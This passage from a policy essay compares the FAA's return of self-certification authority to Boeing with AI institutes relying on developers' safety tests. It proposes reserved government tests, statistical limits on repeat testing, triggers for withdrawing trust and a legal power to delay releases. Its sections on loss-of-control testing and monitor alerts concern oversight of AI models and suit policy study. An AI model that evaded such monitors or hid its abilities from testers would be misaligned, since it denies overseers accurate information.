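This supports the FAA's main argument for returning the authority. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, expects inspectors to spend more time finding defects earlier in production (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The argument depends on having enough inspectors. In March, the Transportation Department's deputy inspector general told Congress that shortages made it difficult to complete all required inspections (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns*).

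### Critics and the pressure for speed

Many relatives of the crash victims never wanted Boeing to regain any of this authority. Hundreds of relatives and friends petitioned the Transportation Department to end the company's right to certify its own aircraft, according to Clifford Law, a firm that publicised their campaign. Senator Maria Cantwell, who led the Senate Commerce Committee, entered a similar letter from the families into the record at a hearing in November 2021 (Office of Senator Cantwell, 2021). She also complained that the FAA had not completed the work of the expert panel that was to advise on Boeing's ODA. Unions representing federal staff had argued since at least 2019 that the agency was handing over too much authority (Claims Journal, 2019).

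An audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2024) found that FAA managers had asked to expand the functions of Boeing's ODA without knowing about open investigations into undue pressure on its members, even though Boeing had reported those allegations to the FAA. AIN (2024) summarised the audit as finding the FAA's efforts to resolve Boeing's production problems "not effective".

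That audit predates the alternating weeks, so it can't show whether the FAA was right in July 2026. The inspector general announced a new audit in November 2026, which may help. It will examine the FAA's oversight of manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). It will also cover the FAA's recently revised method for assessing risk, as the German trade site airliners.de reports in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

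The government wants the FAA to approve new designs faster. On 30 September 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy warned that the United States would fall behind China unless it shortened certification. The MAX 7 had taken more than eight years, and the 777X was more than five years late. *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) describes an FAA proposal from June to write frequently granted exemptions and special conditions into its regulations. Engineers would no longer have to settle the same question for every new aircraft. The change could also make more of their work look routine, and routine tasks are exempt from the 2020 restriction.

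Despite the pressure, the FAA was still withholding approval of the MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, when Duffy spoke. The delay was over a software problem, although Duffy saw no safety concern at the time (*USA wollen neue Verkehrsflugzeuge schneller zertifizieren*).

### Tests an institute should not leave to developers

An AI institute can adopt a version of the 2020 restriction as its own policy. It would check the assumptions about people that underlie a developer's test of a dangerous ability before relying on that test. The strongest candidates for this check are tests for biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of human control, and each needs a different division of work.

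In biology, a government should write and run the tests closest to weapons work, because the questions can be dangerous and officials may know things about weapons that no company should be told. The main assumption to check is who will use the model. If a developer tests its model with novices who have one afternoon, the result reveals little about what a trained chemist could do with it given six months and a laboratory. Developers could still run the benchmarks on general biology.

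Cyber tests are easier to share because success is usually clear, such as whether the model retrieved the protected data. A developer could run the standard cyber ranges, while the institute could keep some ranges secret and run all tests done with safeguards off. The institute would need to check the developer's assumptions about an attacker's time, money and number of attempts. The US government already reserves part of this work for itself through the classified tests under Executive Order 14409.

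An institute can't test for loss of control entirely on its own, because much of the evidence is in the developer's training records and internal monitoring. It can run its own scenarios, as UK AISI does, and should judge the company's safety argument for itself. That argument may assume that an employee will notice a monitor's alert at three in the morning, believe it and stop the model in time, much like Boeing's assumption about pilots. An institute could ask for evidence that staff actually do this, including in unannounced drills.

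Even this short list would strain UK AISI's staff, and CAISI probably couldn't cover it at all. An institute that can't run a reserved test should say so publicly instead of quietly accepting the developer's result.

### Who decides what is critical or routine

The FAA defines the hazard categories and decides whether a task is routine. That is better than letting the manufacturer decide, but the manufacturer still supplies much of the information for these decisions, as Boeing did with MCAS.

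The American AI framework concentrates these decisions even more. The NSA's director helps set the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on developers for money, because their contracts restrict outside work, and they already have secure facilities. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

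The proposal would make the assessors independent of developers, but less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. A centre that relied on the department for contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA that the threshold was wrong. Letting NIST or Congress choose some of the assessors would reduce that problem.

"Routine" needs a definition at least as much as "critical" does, because developers release many models as small updates, and a modest change in training or a new set of tools can greatly improve a model's hacking skills. An institute could treat a test as routine only if it had already repeated that test on an earlier model and reached the same result, and if the developer confirmed in writing that nothing relevant had changed. The institute would settle any disagreement about whether a change was relevant.

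### How much repeat testing can prove

Suppose a developer runs the routine tests and the institute repeats a random selection of them. If the two would disagree at a true rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent repeats all agree is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a perfect record, the 95 per cent upper bound on the disagreement rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

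The results below are illustrative and do not come from any institute's records.

| Repeats without a disagreement | Upper bound on the disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

After 12 repeats with no disagreement, the developer's results could still be wrong, or at least disputed, about one time in five. If the true rate of disagreement were 10 per cent, an institute would have a 28 per cent chance of finding none in 12 repeats.

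Aircraft factories can supply samples large enough to do much better. At 42 aircraft a month, Boeing would build 300 MAXs in just over seven months, and the FAA could in principle reinspect every one. If a developer released six models a year and an institute repeated two tests on each, the institute would get 12 comparisons a year and need 25 years to reach 300. By then the older comparisons would have lost much of their value, because successive models differ far more than successive MAXs do.

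An institute can't get around this by counting every question in a test as a separate repeat, because if the developer gave its model the wrong tools, that mistake would affect all 300 questions. Rechecking the scores of 300 randomly chosen runs would mainly help show how often the developer had marked a run wrongly. The model might still have been capable of much more than it showed in any of the runs.

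A good record over a few releases is therefore weak grounds for handing critical tests to a developer. Repeating the developer's tests is more useful for catching problems, especially if the developer doesn't know beforehand which tests the institute will choose. If the results disagree, that doesn't necessarily mean anyone was dishonest, but the institute should find the cause before it relies on that developer's next result.

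### When to withdraw trust and how to restore it

The FAA needs no particular trigger to rescind a delegation. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill would do better to agree on some triggers beforehand, so that acting on them looks less like a personal accusation. They could include any of the following:

- The developer changed a model after testing and did not tell the institute before release.
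- A repeated critical test found a much stronger ability than the developer had reported.
- The developer knew of an incident that affected how the institute should run or interpret a test, and withheld it.
- A manager pressed a safety tester to change a result or tried to stop the tester from talking to the institute.

To withdraw trust, the institute would stop using the company's results for that kind of test and run its own. If it lacked the staff, it would state publicly that nobody outside the company had checked the results. An embarrassed developer might then end the institute's access, so even this modest sanction works better if the institute has a legal right to test.

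The FAA's staged return of Boeing's authority is worth copying, with a few changes. The institute could set numerical conditions in advance, then split the testing with the developer for a period and repeat some of the developer's tests. Whoever approves the return of authority should first have to check one combined record of complaints and open investigations. FAA managers evidently didn't have to do this when they tried to expand Boeing's functions.

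### A power to delay a release

An institute that decided for itself which tests to run would still need enough time to run them. To get that time, it would need a law requiring developers to give notice of certain models and wait a fixed period before releasing them. The law would also have to pause the waiting period if a developer withheld something the testers needed.

American merger law already works roughly like this. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more documents, the wait normally lasts until 30 days after the companies supply them. Officials must go to court to block the merger permanently. A similar rule for AI would let an institute delay a model's release without certifying the model as safe.

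Current proposals and laws stop short of this in different ways. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make release depend on taking part in government tests and supplying information, but it sets no safety standard that a model must pass. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, a shortage of testers would favour the developer, because a missed deadline would not delay the launch. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines for refusing. This power is better suited to models already on the market than to those about to be released.

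Developers object most often to the lost time, as industry representatives did over the 90 days in the draft executive order. Comparisons with China are as common in AI as in Duffy's speeches about aircraft, and no American or British waiting period would have stopped Moonshot AI from releasing Kimi K3. The objection is strong against waits of several months, but much weaker against two or three weeks for a few models whose early tests have already shown a dangerous ability.

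A power to delay releases could also miss dangerous models. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. One of his objections was that smaller, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This is a good reason to base the delay power on what a model can do instead of how much computation was used to train it. Early tests would then have to cover smaller models too.

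Political misuse is the most serious danger. An administration in a dispute with a developer could use safety testing as a pretext to hold back its products, and the events of 2026 make this easy to imagine. But neither the June restrictions nor the September request to withhold models from Britain needed a law allowing officials to delay releases. Such a law could also limit officials by allowing delays only for listed dangers, requiring written reasons, letting a court review those reasons quickly, and ending each delay automatically after a few weeks. The June directive had no comparable public process.

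Even a well-designed power to delay releases would leave one gap, because a developer can use a model internally for months without releasing it. Anthropic was doing this with Model 2 in July 2026. Aviation has no real equivalent, since an airliner can't carry passengers before it has its certificates. To cover models in internal use, the waiting period would have to begin before the company's own staff started using them widely.
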